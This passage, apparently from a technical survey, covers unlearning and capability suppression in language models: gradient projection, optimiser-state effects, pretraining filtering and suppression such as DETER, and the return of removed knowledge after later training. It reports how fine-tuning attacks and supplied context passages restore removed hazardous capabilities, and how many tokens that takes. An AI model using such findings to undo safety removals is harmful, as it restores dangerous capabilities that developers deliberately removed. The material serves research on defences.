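For language models, *FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) prioritizes retention by projecting the forgetting gradient, but only when its cosine with the retain gradient is negative. It then adds the two gradients with chosen weights (fifth row of the table). Every update requires computing both gradients separately, plus a dot product, but FALCON limits the computation by changing a single layer. It picks the layer where the activations for the forget and retain sets share the least information.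 In Mistral-7B, such layers also had gradient cosines closer to zero.

Projection made a modest difference in their ablation, which removed one component of the method at a time. They unlearned the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from Yi-6B-Chat, which scored 61.8 on MMLU beforehand. Its MMLU score fell to 60.3 with projection and 58.4 without it, while its WMDP score was almost the same, at 27.5 and 27.4. On this one model, projection therefore avoided a little over half of the damage to utility without visibly weakening forgetting.

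All of these experiments pair forgetting with data the model had already learned. When a developer fine-tunes on new text, the learning gradient starts large and changes as the model learns. The formulas apply equally well to that case, but the measured gains may not carry over.

### Giving one aim priority by nesting

Nested, or bi-level, optimisation builds the priority into the problem. One version is

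$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell(\theta;R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta').$$

The developer wants the weights with the best utility among those that forget as well as possible. The bi-level method BLUR uses this structure. *OFMU* (2025) also puts forgetting in the inner problem, with a penalty on the similarity of the forgetting and utility gradients, and repairs utility in the outer problem. Plain gradient ascent fits this structure badly because its loss has no minimum, so the inner problem needs either a different loss or a fixed number of steps.

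An exact method would have to solve the inner problem before every outer step and compute how its solution changes with the weights. Practical algorithms approximate this, for example by taking several inner steps for each outer step, and every inner step requires computing another gradient.

*Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) nests the objectives more loosely, to avoid conflicts between their gradients. The general idea is to measure one loss after a trial step on the other, much as Ready2Unlearn does when it prepares a model for later deletion. If $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the two losses and $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step, then

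$$\mathcal{L}_1(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_2)\approx\mathcal{L}_1(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_1\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_2.$$

Lowering this quantity favours weights where the two gradients point in similar directions. UNO's penalty is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular, while this term keeps decreasing as they become more aligned. The extra term is the same whichever loss is used for the trial step, so by itself it gives neither aim strict priority. Differentiating through the trial step also requires second derivatives, unless the method drops them to save time.

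The right order depends on why the developer wants the model to forget. A developer who has to honour an erasure request would put forgetting first and accept slower learning. One who uses forgetting only to improve the fine-tuned model has no reason to let it slow learning.

### What the optimiser remembers

So far, each step has used only the current gradient. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep a running average of past gradients, called the first moment or momentum, and another of their squares, called the second moment. The first moment follows

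$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t,$$

and the weights move against $m_t$, scaled by the second moment. A common value of $\beta$ is 0.9.

Suppose a developer takes one forgetting step after every five learning steps, using the same optimiser with a momentum coefficient of 0.9. At the forgetting step, the current forgetting gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the momentum average. Forgetting gradients from 6, 12 and more steps earlier bring the total to $0.1/(1-0.9^6)$, or about 0.21. Learning gradients make up the other 79 per cent, so if the gradients are about the same size, the update at the forgetting step comes mostly from learning. Each forgetting gradient also continues to act during the learning steps that follow. About 10 per cent of its total effect on the momentum falls in its own step and another 37 per cent in the next five. With one forgetting step in every hundred, forgetting gradients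 would make up only about 10 per cent of the momentum at the forgetting step.

A developer can project the current forgetting gradient so that it is perpendicular to the learning gradient, but if the projected gradient is then passed to Adam, the actual change in the weights may no longer be perpendicular. Adam mixes the projected gradient with older gradients and rescales the update to each weight separately.

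One remedy is to keep separate optimiser states for forgetting and learning, as DualOptim does. This worked well on image models but brought only small gains on language models. *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because the two gradients do not always conflict in language models. The cosine similarity between them varied widely during unlearning, and complete separation discards whatever they have in common.

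DualOptim+ keeps a shared base state $B$, updated with every gradient, and a separate delta state for each objective. The delta for forgetting follows

$$\Delta_f\leftarrow\beta\Delta_f+(1-\beta)(g_f-\hat B),$$

where $g_f$ is the gradient of the forgetting loss and $\hat B$ is the base state with a correction for its start at zero. A forgetting step uses $\hat B+\hat\Delta_f$, with the same correction to the delta, and a learning step uses the corresponding sum for learning. If the two gradients are the same on average, the deltas shrink to zero and the method behaves like alternation with one shared state. If they are opposed in the right proportion, the base shrinks to zero and the method behaves like two separate optimisers. The second moment gets the same treatment.

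Zhong and colleagues compared the four arrangements over 300 updates. The alternating ones used one forgetting step for every five retain steps. On TOFU, they removed 5 per cent of the invented authors by training the model to say that it does not know. In another test, they made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people by pushing its predictions about them towards maximum uncertainty. The scores below cover what the models should have kept, so higher is better.

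| Test | Joint | Alternating, shared state | Alternating, separate states | DualOptim+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Phi-1.5: utility | 36.26 | 47.81 | 49.50 | 51.52 |
| TOFU, Llama 2: utility | 55.63 | 73.93 | 73.64 | 75.91 |
| Real people, Llama 3: utility | 24.53 | 35.23 | 37.51 | 48.40 |
| Same model: school maths (GSM8K) | 62.34 | 63.68 | 37.07 | 73.44 |
| Same model: trivia (TriviaQA) | 29.61 | 38.30 | 37.45 | 28.08 |

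Switching from joint updates to alternating ones gives the largest and steadiest gain in utility on TOFU. Some of this gain may come from the ratio of forgetting to learning steps, since the joint method applied a forgetting gradient at all 300 updates and the alternating methods at only 50. The ratio probably doesn't explain all of it. In a separate check on Phi-1.5, alternating one to one scored 55.82 overall, while the joint method scored at most 53.76 across the weights and learning rates tried.

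Separate states are a less reliable improvement. With them, Llama 3 scored more than 26 points lower on school maths than with a shared state, although forgetting was about equally strong. The shared base of DualOptim+ prevented that drop, and the model kept most of its original score of 76.12, but it did worse on trivia than with plain alternation. When the same model was trained to say "I don't know" about the 20 people, DualOptim+ at full precision also scored slightly lower overall than plain alternation (52.90 against 53.45), though a version with compressed states reached 55.45.

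DualOptim+ also did best in a test with no forgetting, where Llama 2 learned coding, science and maths tasks together. Its compressed version averaged 67.14, against 65.22 for a shared state and 64.36 for separate states, and all of the gain was in maths.

In the test on Phi-1.5, three sets of optimiser state used 39.04 gigabytes of memory per processor, compared with 33.26 for a shared state. Storing the states with 8-bit numbers reduced this to 33.68. Running time rose by only about 6 per cent.

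The overall score of DualOptim+ varied only modestly with the ratio of retain steps to forgetting steps. With 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 or 14 retain steps for each forgetting step, it stayed between 58.16 and 61.30, and it was highest at 5. More retain steps generally protected utility and weakened forgetting. A developer who suppresses a topic throughout pretraining must also choose a ratio, and whether the two kinds of step share optimizer states, but for a run with far more steps.

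### Influence left in the optimiser state

Optimiser memory also matters after the developer has removed a data source. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) studied this with subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output although the output does not mention it. In the main experiment, a small Qwen model trained on lists of numbers produced by a teacher that favoured owls, while a matched control trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. Both models then continued training on the same data, which came from neither teacher.

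When the source ended, Xu copied parts of the training state from the owl run into the control run. Copying only the first moment left the control's weights and outputs unchanged at first, but over the following updates its weights and internal activations began to diverge from those of the untouched control. Copying both the weights and the first moment reproduced nearly all of the owl data's effect, but copying the weights alone did not. In one run, Xu traced about 90 per cent of the source's contribution to the first moment 24 updates later.

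Later training determined how the stored influence affected behaviour. Xu carried the same difference in training state through three continuations designed to push behaviour in different directions. The owl preference, measured as a difference in log-likelihood, changed on average by −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. After the neutral continuation, a test for owl preference would have found almost no effect, although the difference in the weights was still sizeable.

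The main experiments did not involve unlearning, and the language models had at most 1.1 billion weights, but the results suggest a gap in any unlearning procedure that edits only the weights. Suppose a provider trains on some records, unlearns them from the weights and then resumes training with the saved optimiser state. The first moment still contains gradients from those records, and further updates will add them to the weights. With $\beta=0.9$, a gradient's contribution to the average falls to about half a per cent of its initial value after 50 updates, but its effect on the weights can remain. Resetting the first moment before training resumes would remove the leftover gradients.

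### Forgetting in order to learn better

Developers may also insert forgetting steps without a deletion request, because old knowledge can interfere with a new task. An early form of this is refresh learning, from *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024), an ICLR paper on models that learn tasks one after another. The model first unlearns the data it is currently training on and then relearns them.

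It seems odd that this should help, but a simplified version shows how it can. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the current data and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. The model takes an ascent step of size $\gamma$, then an ordinary step of size $\eta$ from the new position. The total change in the weights is approximately

$$-(\eta-\gamma)\,g-\eta\gamma\,Hg.$$

The first term is ordinary learning at a reduced rate. The second term moves the weights towards flatter parts of the loss surface, because $Hg$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|g\|^2$. Later updates there do less harm to what the model has learned. The full method also adds noise and adjusts the ascent step according to each weight's importance. Refresh learning does not aim to make the model permanently forget anything.

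*Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses different data for forgetting and learning. Its method, Learning With Forgetting, improves fine-tuning on one task by making the model forget some of what it knows about another.

The developer usually has no access to the pretraining data, so Jiang and colleagues take questions from the task to be forgotten, show the base model three worked examples, and record its answers. The resulting texts represent what the model knows about the task, whether or not the answers are correct.

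They then score each text $x$ for how safe it would be to forget. The forgetting confidence is

$$\text{FC}(x)=\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\alpha\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial\theta_i}-\theta^*_i\right)^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta^*$ for the weights after ordinary fine-tuning on the new task. $F_i$ is the Fisher information, which estimates how important weight $i$ is to that task. The score measures how far the model would be from $\theta^*$ after one step of learning $x$. If one weight has to move from 0 to 1 and $F=4$, a text that would push it to 0.5 scores 0.5, and a text that would push it to −0.5 scores 4.5.

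Multiplying out the square relates the score to the dot products above. Let $d=\theta^*-\theta$ be the total movement that fine-tuning requires, and $g$ the gradient of the loss on $x$. Apart from a constant that is the same for every text,

$$\text{FC}(x)=\alpha\sum_i F_i d_i g_i+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_i F_i g_i^2.$$

Gradient ascent on $x$ moves the weights along $+g$. If the first sum is large and positive, fine-tuning moves them in roughly the same direction. Texts with high scores therefore tend to be ones whose removal helps the new task, though the second sum also favours texts with large gradients. A developer handling an erasure request cannot choose the forget set this way, and some of the requested data may well score low.

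The last stage is the fine-tuning itself. For every $N$ learning samples, with $N=7$ in the experiments, the model sees one high-scoring text under gradient ascent. The loss for such a group is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{7}\ell(x_j)-\beta_u\,\ell(x_u),$$

where $x_u$ is the text to forget and $\beta_u$ is 0.1 or 0.05. With a batch size of four, one forgetting sample appears in every second batch. This is a very light dose: at $\beta_u=0.1$, forgetting has a seventieth of the weight of learning.

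Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with five question-answering tasks. They fine-tuned on one task for a single epoch while forgetting the other four:

| Learning task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 19.71 | 21.08 |
| Elementary science | 42.98 | 45.36 |
| Sentiment | 49.55 | 50.59 |
| Dentistry | 36.87 | 37.41 |
| Psychology | 46.42 | 50.10 |

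Average accuracy rose slightly, from 39.1 to 40.9 per cent. In maths, the gain is 18 more correct answers on the standard 1,319-problem test, which could be due to chance. The improvement on all five tasks is better evidence, and all five also improved with an 8-billion-weight Llama model and, by smaller margins, with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Forgetting a single task was riskier. Accuracy in dentistry fell by 4.5 per cent of its original value when the model forgot elementary science, and by 4.1 per cent when it forgot psychology. Jiang and colleagues attribute these drops to a shortage of high-scoring texts in those pairs.

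To test the effect of timing, they moved all the forgetting to before fine-tuning and kept the ratio of forgetting to learning samples the same. When the model forgot the other four tasks this way, its accuracy in elementary science fell by 73.9 per cent of its original value, whereas regular alternation had raised it by 5.5 per cent. An uninterrupted run of gradient ascent probably destroyed general abilities that one epoch of fine-tuning could not restore. Placing the forgetting samples at random during fine-tuning did less harm, but was still worse than regular spacing in four of the five tasks. In psychology it was slightly better, with a gain of 9.5 per cent against 7.9.

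The researchers estimate that the scoring adds about as much computation as one epoch of training on the self-generated texts. The total computation is higher because the developer also has to generate those texts and fine-tune once in the ordinary way to find $\theta^*$.

The method is not designed to delete anything reliably. In about half of the task pairs, accuracy on the forgotten task fell by nearly 100 per cent, while in others, especially those involving dentistry or psychology, it hardly changed. Some of the large drops were superficial. When the model learned maths, whose answers are numbers, and forgot a multiple-choice task, it could still reason coherently about multiple-choice questions but ended with a number instead of a letter. It made the same mistake on multiple-choice tasks it was supposed to keep. Even with maths excluded, the change in accuracy on tasks that were neither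 learned nor forgotten ranged from a gain of 4.8 per cent to a loss of 17.4 per cent, depending on the pair.

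## Suppressing a domain while pretraining continues

A developer who knows before pretraining that a model should not learn some subject can suppress it throughout the run. This suits capabilities, such as dangerous biology, because the developer can collect typical text in advance. It does little for erasure requests, which usually arrive after the model has learned the records.

The simplest way to suppress a domain is to leave it out of the training data. A newer approach also uses some of the excluded text for suppression steps between ordinary training steps. Researchers judge both by tamper resistance, which is how much fine-tuning on the domain it takes to restore the removed capability. This matters most for open-weight models because their weights are public.

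### Filtering the corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more blocklisted terms, or 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. That classifier used less than 1 per cent of the training computation, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

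They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers related to biological threats, and measured accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards they were compared with. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, but it did not bring back the biology knowledge in the filtered models.

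However, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as any other model. Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also dispute that missing information is the only reason the filtered models recover slowly, since other properties of the weights affect recovery speed too.

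Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. The developer can ignore the loss on those tokens but leave them visible as context, or replace them with a placeholder so the model never sees them.

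Token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same damage to medicine, and its effect grew with model size. For models with 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford estimated that an unfiltered model would predict medical text as badly as one trained using token filtering with placeholders after about 1/7,000 of the pretraining computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects.

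The method depends on good labels. Small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much weaker. In larger models, lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text than necessary could largely make up for a poor classifier, but it also somewhat reduced performance elsewhere.

### Adding suppression steps

Filtering gives the model no signal about the unwanted subject, but the model can still learn some of it from related material or documents that the filter missed. In an online forum discussion about distillation after unlearning, a commenter had earlier proposed, as a guess, using the harmful text as a negative example. This would multiply the loss $\ell(\theta;x)$ by −1 when $x$ is harmful, whereas filtering multiplies it by 0. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly suggests that running tamper-resistance algorithms for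 a long time or during pretraining might make their effects harder to undo.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested the idea in *DETER*. First, a classifier ranks the documents in the corpus by medical content. The developer then takes out the highest-ranked documents until the removed documents account for 20 per cent of all tokens, and keeps the highest-ranked of these, which make up 5 per cent of all tokens, as the forget set.

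The two cut-offs differ because one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. On test documents, the 20 per cent cut caught 99 per cent of the medical ones, but only 45 per cent of what it removed was medical. That is fairly safe, since the model only misses some useful text. Putting a useful document in the forget set is worse, because the model then trains against it, so the 5 per cent cut used there was much stricter. About 94 per cent of the documents it selected were medical, though it found only half of the medical documents.

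Pretraining then runs on the filtered corpus. After every $P$ training steps, the developer takes $S$ suppression steps on the forget set, at $c$ times the current learning rate $\eta_t$. With gradient ascent and a plain optimiser, each suppression step would be

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta_t\nabla\ell(\theta;F).$$

The main schedule has $P=50$, $S=1$ and $c=5$ and begins at the first step, so it adds 200 suppression steps to every 10,000 training steps. As a rough measure of the dose, the learning rates of the suppression steps sum to $200\times5=1{,}000$ units, a tenth of the 10,000 units for ordinary training. The suppression steps add only about 2 per cent to the computation, because a large step takes no more computation than a small one.

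The method has no separate retain term. The 50 training steps between two suppression steps are meant to serve the same purpose. In a small test with a different forgetting loss, adding a retain term more than tripled the compute for each suppression but barely changed resistance, which was 1.43 times that of filtering with the term and 1.42 times without it.

### How much fine-tuning undoes it

Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight. Medicine again stood in for a dangerous subject. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and counted how many fine-tuning tokens it needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus. For each model, they searched over learning rates and schedules and used the fastest attack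 they found.

The table gives the tokens needed, in millions, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. RMU was applied after pretraining to the model with document filtering, and it used as many forget-set tokens as DETER did during pretraining.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
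| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

The advantage at the largest size is big in relative terms, but the absolute amounts are tiny. At 40,960 tokens per fine-tuning step, the filtered model caught up after two or three steps and the suppressed one after about 51, or 2.09 million tokens. That is 0.010 per cent of what the model had seen in pretraining, so the extra training would hardly hinder an attacker with some medical text.

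How much resistance grows with model size also depends on the unit. Measured in tokens, DETER's resistance rose more than fivefold, from 0.39 to 2.09 million. As a share of pretraining, it fell from about 0.017 to 0.010 per cent, because the larger model had trained on nine times as much text. Filtering's share fell much faster, from about 0.006 to 0.0005 per cent. So suppression roughly kept pace with the size of the training run, while filtering did not. This is encouraging, but a weaker result than the ratio of 20 suggests.

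The comparison that best isolates timing used a model with 521 million weights. Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same forget set after pretraining, with a penalty that kept the model's other predictions close to the original ones. The resulting model needed only 1.06 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, compared with 13.53 times for DETER at a similar general loss. But it had also suppressed medicine far less before the fine-tuning, with a PubMed loss 0.47 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 11.10 above for DETER. Stopping at the same general loss is a fair way to compare the methods, but it leaves open whether DETER's suppression is more durable at equal strength or whether developers can simply suppress much harder during pretraining before general performance suffers.

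Matching the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text did not fully restore medical question answering. When the 521M models reached that loss, their average loss on correct answers to medical questions was still higher than the unfiltered model's, by 2.32 for DETER, 2.34 for token filtering and 1.54 for document filtering. DETER therefore had no advantage over token filtering on this measure. In longer attacks, which trained the largest model on up to 16 million tokens, the DETER models stayed worse at medicine than the document-filtered ones, but token filtering matched DETER by the end.

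Each model came from a single pretraining run. The three repetitions changed only the order of the fine-tuning data, so they don't measure how much the result would vary across pretraining runs. The experiments also cover only medicine, and only models far smaller than current commercial ones.

### The cost to biology and everything else

Before the attack, the largest models had these losses relative to the unfiltered model. The last three columns show the loss on the correct answers to questions.

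| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

An increase of 0.59 means that each token of a correct biology answer became about 45 per cent less likely, on geometric average. Most of that drop came from filtering, which alone made the tokens about 36 per cent less likely. For medical answers under DETER, the probability fell to about a sixtieth.

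The harm to biology was much greater in the smallest model, at +1.01, twice that of filtering alone. It was +0.73 and +0.70 at the next two sizes. The improvement at 1,030M may be partly due to a gentler setting, since Glarou and Jaggi lowered $c$ from 5 to 3 there to keep general performance comparable. At that size they also raised the share of tokens removed by token filtering from 15 to 20 per cent, which is one reason token filtering looks more harmful in the table.

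The small increases in loss on general text are averages, and the loss rose more on the general questions. At 1,030M, filtering raised the loss on these questions by 0.03 and DETER raised it by 0.16. A developer who checked only how well the model predicts ordinary text would miss most of the damage.

### Budgets from different experiments

DETER's 2 million tokens and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* don't show that filtering works better, because the two experiments measured resistance differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning restored accuracy on hazardous biology questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and they tuned the attack to reach that point as fast as possible. Their document-filtered model reached it after 0.10 million tokens, around 3,000 times fewer than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*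 withstood. Filtering was the only protection in both cases, so the gap must come from differences in the threshold, attack, subject, data and models.

Rathi and Radford also counted the PubMed tokens a model needed to match the unfiltered one, but their ranking differed from DETER's. Their largest models needed 1.5 times fewer tokens after RMU than after document filtering, and 13 times fewer than after token filtering with placeholders. In DETER's experiments, RMU led to a higher token count than document filtering. This is likely because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that was already filtered, whereas Rathi and Radford used it as an alternative to filtering. The figure of 7,000 measures the pretraining computation behind a given level of medical knowledge, so it doesn't directly measure how long an attacker must fine-tune.

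### When suppression should start

Suppression can begin at the first training step or after the model has learned some language. Glarou and Jaggi compared starts after 0, 20 and 60 per cent of pretraining. They applied suppression every 50, 40 and 20 training steps respectively, so that each model had the same number of suppression steps (200 in a run of 10,000 steps). They also adjusted $c$ so that the models had about the same general loss.

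| Model size | Start | Fine-tuning needed ÷ filtering | Loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0% | 3.05 | +1.01 |
| 113M | 20% | 3.01 | +0.90 |
| 113M | 60% | 3.67 | +1.18 |
| 224M | 0% | 4.07 | +0.73 |
| 224M | 20% | 6.11 | +0.72 |
| 224M | 60% | 6.78 | +0.96 |
| 521M | 0% | 13.53 | +0.70 |
| 521M | 60% | 16.01 | +1.02 |

Starting latest gave the most resistance at every size but also did the most damage to biology. At 521M, starting from the beginning kept about 85 per cent of the resistance and avoided nearly a third of the damage, which seems a good trade. At 224M, starting at 20 per cent looks better than either extreme. Closer spacing did not explain the advantage of starting late. When the smallest model took a suppression step every 20 training steps from the beginning, it needed only 2.77 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering.

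Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in pretraining has not yet separated medical knowledge from the features that support other subjects, so gradient ascent at that stage damages both. Larger models might separate them sooner, which would explain why an early start becomes more attractive as model size increases. They did not examine the models' internals to test this, and they did not vary when unlearning started at 1,030M.

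According to Glarou and Jaggi, Rathi and Radford found that their loss masking was less effective when it started later. This makes sense, because the model can learn medicine from unfiltered text during the delay. DETER, by contrast, filters the corpus from the beginning whatever the suppression schedule, so delaying suppression doesn't expose the model to the medical documents that were removed.

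In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of interventions meant to make a model respond safely to harmful requests rather than to remove a subject. They rewrote harmful documents with warnings and context, added examples of refusals, and, in some runs, marked unsafe text with a special tag. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced these data after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the run. They trained another model only on safe text.

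The best time to start depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20 or 60 per cent produced the fewest harmful answers, straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school maths, starting at around 20 per cent worked best. Sam and colleagues also tried a search procedure that discards continuations when the model predicts that the unsafe tag will come next. This procedure worked best when the tags had been present from the start, presumably because the model had more time to learn what they meant. Against automatically optimised attack prompts, however, it worked better with a start at 20 or 60 per cent.

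Glarou and Jaggi oversimplify this work when they summarise it as showing that introducing safety data earlier generally makes safety more robust to later fine-tuning. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues answer that more data did not consistently produce safer models, which suggests that timing itself has some effect. For a developer planning suppression, the main lesson is probably to test more than one starting point, because the evidence does not support a general rule in either direction.

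All of DETER's schedules continue suppression to the end of pretraining, so they don't show what would happen if the developer stopped suppressing the domain halfway, or if ordinary instruction tuning followed.

### Separate optimiser states

DETER keeps one set of optimiser statistics for training steps and another for suppression steps. Separate statistics gave mixed results in the fine-tuning experiments with DualOptim+, but the case for them is stronger during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi compared separate and shared statistics under AdamW and under Muon, which they used in their main experiments. The losses below are for medical and biology papers, relative to the unfiltered model.

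| Model and optimiser | Statistics | Medical text | Biology text | Fine-tuning needed ÷ filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M, Muon | Separate | +0.47 | +0.57 | 1.66 |
| 113M, Muon | Shared | +10.99 | +25.60 | 1.62 |
| 113M, AdamW | Separate | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93 |
| 113M, AdamW | Shared | +13.83 | +14.13 | 1.79 |
| 224M, AdamW | Separate | +8.11 | +2.02 | 3.35 |
| 224M, AdamW | Shared | +25.23 | +54.10 | 2.47 |

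Sharing suppressed performance on medical text far more, but almost all of the extra suppression vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the models ended up no harder to attack. Their predictions of biology papers had also become useless. Loss on general text was about the same in each pair, so it did not reveal this damage. These are single fine-tuning runs with gentler suppression than in the main experiments, but the differences in biology are too large for that to matter much.

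Separating only the momentum was not enough, because the smallest AdamW model's general performance became much worse when it had separate first moments but shared second moments. Full separation requires a second set of statistics, which adds about 50 per cent to the memory that AdamW needs for weights, gradients and optimiser state, and about a third for Muon in large models.

### Which loss to use

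Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six alternatives in the 113M model:

- A truncated version stops pushing once a token is less likely than under a uniform guess over the vocabulary.
- Maximum entropy makes the whole prediction as uncertain as possible.
- Local entropy evens out only the 5,000 highest-scoring tokens.
- Uniform-target self-distillation lowers the correct token to the probability of a uniform guess and keeps the proportions among the others.
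- Past-self distillation trains the model to imitate its own checkpoint from early in pretraining.
- Small-model distillation trains it to imitate a model with 61 million weights that was pretrained on the filtered corpus.

Gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general loss. At roughly equal general loss, imitating the checkpoint from 5 per cent of the way through pretraining required 1.42 times as much fine-tuning as filtering, and gradient ascent required at least 1.81 times as much. Imitating the untrained model was barely better than filtering alone, requiring 1.04 times as much.

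The researchers' explanation is that gradient ascent makes the correct medical continuation less likely without specifying a replacement, while ordinary training supplies useful predictions everywhere else. The alternatives all rely on some assumption about what the model should predict on medical text, which may make them less effective. An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* is loosely consistent with this. O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing false information about biological threats to the last stage of pretraining and found no convincing gain over filtering. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

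But the comparison of losses was not entirely even. In the 113M model, Glarou and Jaggi tested gradient ascent at four suppression strengths and the alternatives at only one or two each, and every point came from a single fine-tuning run. The ranking seemed to hold at 224M, where they repeated the test with the most promising losses. The alternatives would need more tuning before we could be confident that gradient ascent, the simplest loss, is the best.

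### Whole documents, single tokens and the need for a filter

Selecting individual tokens works better than dropping whole documents for filtering, but the evidence so far favors whole documents for suppression. In the 113M model trained with Muon, suppressing whole documents raised the fine-tuning requirement to 3.05 times that of filtering. Suppressing only the medical tokens raised it to 2.43 or 2.94 times, depending on how strictly the classifier chose them, at about the same general loss. Token-level suppression did affect biology less. Glarou and Jaggi think noisy token labels may partly explain its weaker result. Their forget set was also so heavily medical that it contained little harmless text to spare. A longer pretraining run would need more forget-set text, probably from more mixed documents, which could make token selection worthwhile.

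At least in the smallest model, suppression made medical knowledge harder to restore even without a filter, when the model trained on medical documents as usual. Combining suppression with document filtering gave clearly more resistance for the same general loss. Without the filter, the training steps teach medicine while the suppression steps oppose it, so the gradient conflict from fine-tuning continues throughout pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model might have the capacity to satisfy both, by keeping the knowledge and learning to hide it on text that resembles the forget set. If they are right, filtering becomes more important as models grow. Token filtering would reduce the conflict further, because it also removes medical passages from documents that pass the document filter, but they left combining it with suppression for future work.

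## How later training brings removed knowledge back

Suppose a provider has made its model forget that Mira Holt, an invented novelist, came from Tartu. The next monthly update includes several hundred short biographies of other novelists but never mentions her, and afterwards the model again answers "Tartu" when asked where she came from. This is re-emergence because, barring a lucky guess, the answer must come from something the unlearning left in the weights. If the update had included an obituary that named her home town, the model could have learned the answer from that, which would be re-teaching.

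Re-teaching and re-emergence call for different responses. A provider that wants to prevent re-teaching can search the update data for the fact. This doesn't help against re-emergence, because the data don't contain the fact. Some updates fall in between, such as an article about Holt's primary school in Tartu that doesn't state where she came from but makes it easy to guess. Giving the same update to a retrained control, which never knew the fact, shows how much a model could learn about it from the update data alone.

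### The first experiments

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) brought removed knowledge back by ordinary fine-tuning on text that left out the answers. They presented this as an attack and called the effect benign relearning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on some of the same question-and-answer pairs, leaving out every pair that mentioned a chosen book. When the unlearning was light, the fine-tuned model named that book in more than 70 per cent of tests. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder, as did fine-tuning for more than 40 steps.

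To rule out the possibility that the text itself was re-teaching the removed knowledge, the researchers gave the same text to a model that had never learned about the authors. It named none of the missing books, before or after. In a similar check on Harry Potter passages, overlap with the original wording also did not rise, going from 0.145 to 0.141. The researchers did not run this check for WMDP and relied instead on keeping direct answers out of the text. This is a weaker safeguard because a model might work out some answers from general knowledge of the subject.

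In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) removed biology knowledge from two chat models using either RMU or LLMU, which here combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set. They then fine-tuned the models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages not chosen for their subject. The table gives accuracy (%) on biology-related questions from MMLU.

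| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 64.6 | 7.4 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.6 | 9.7 | 59.9 |
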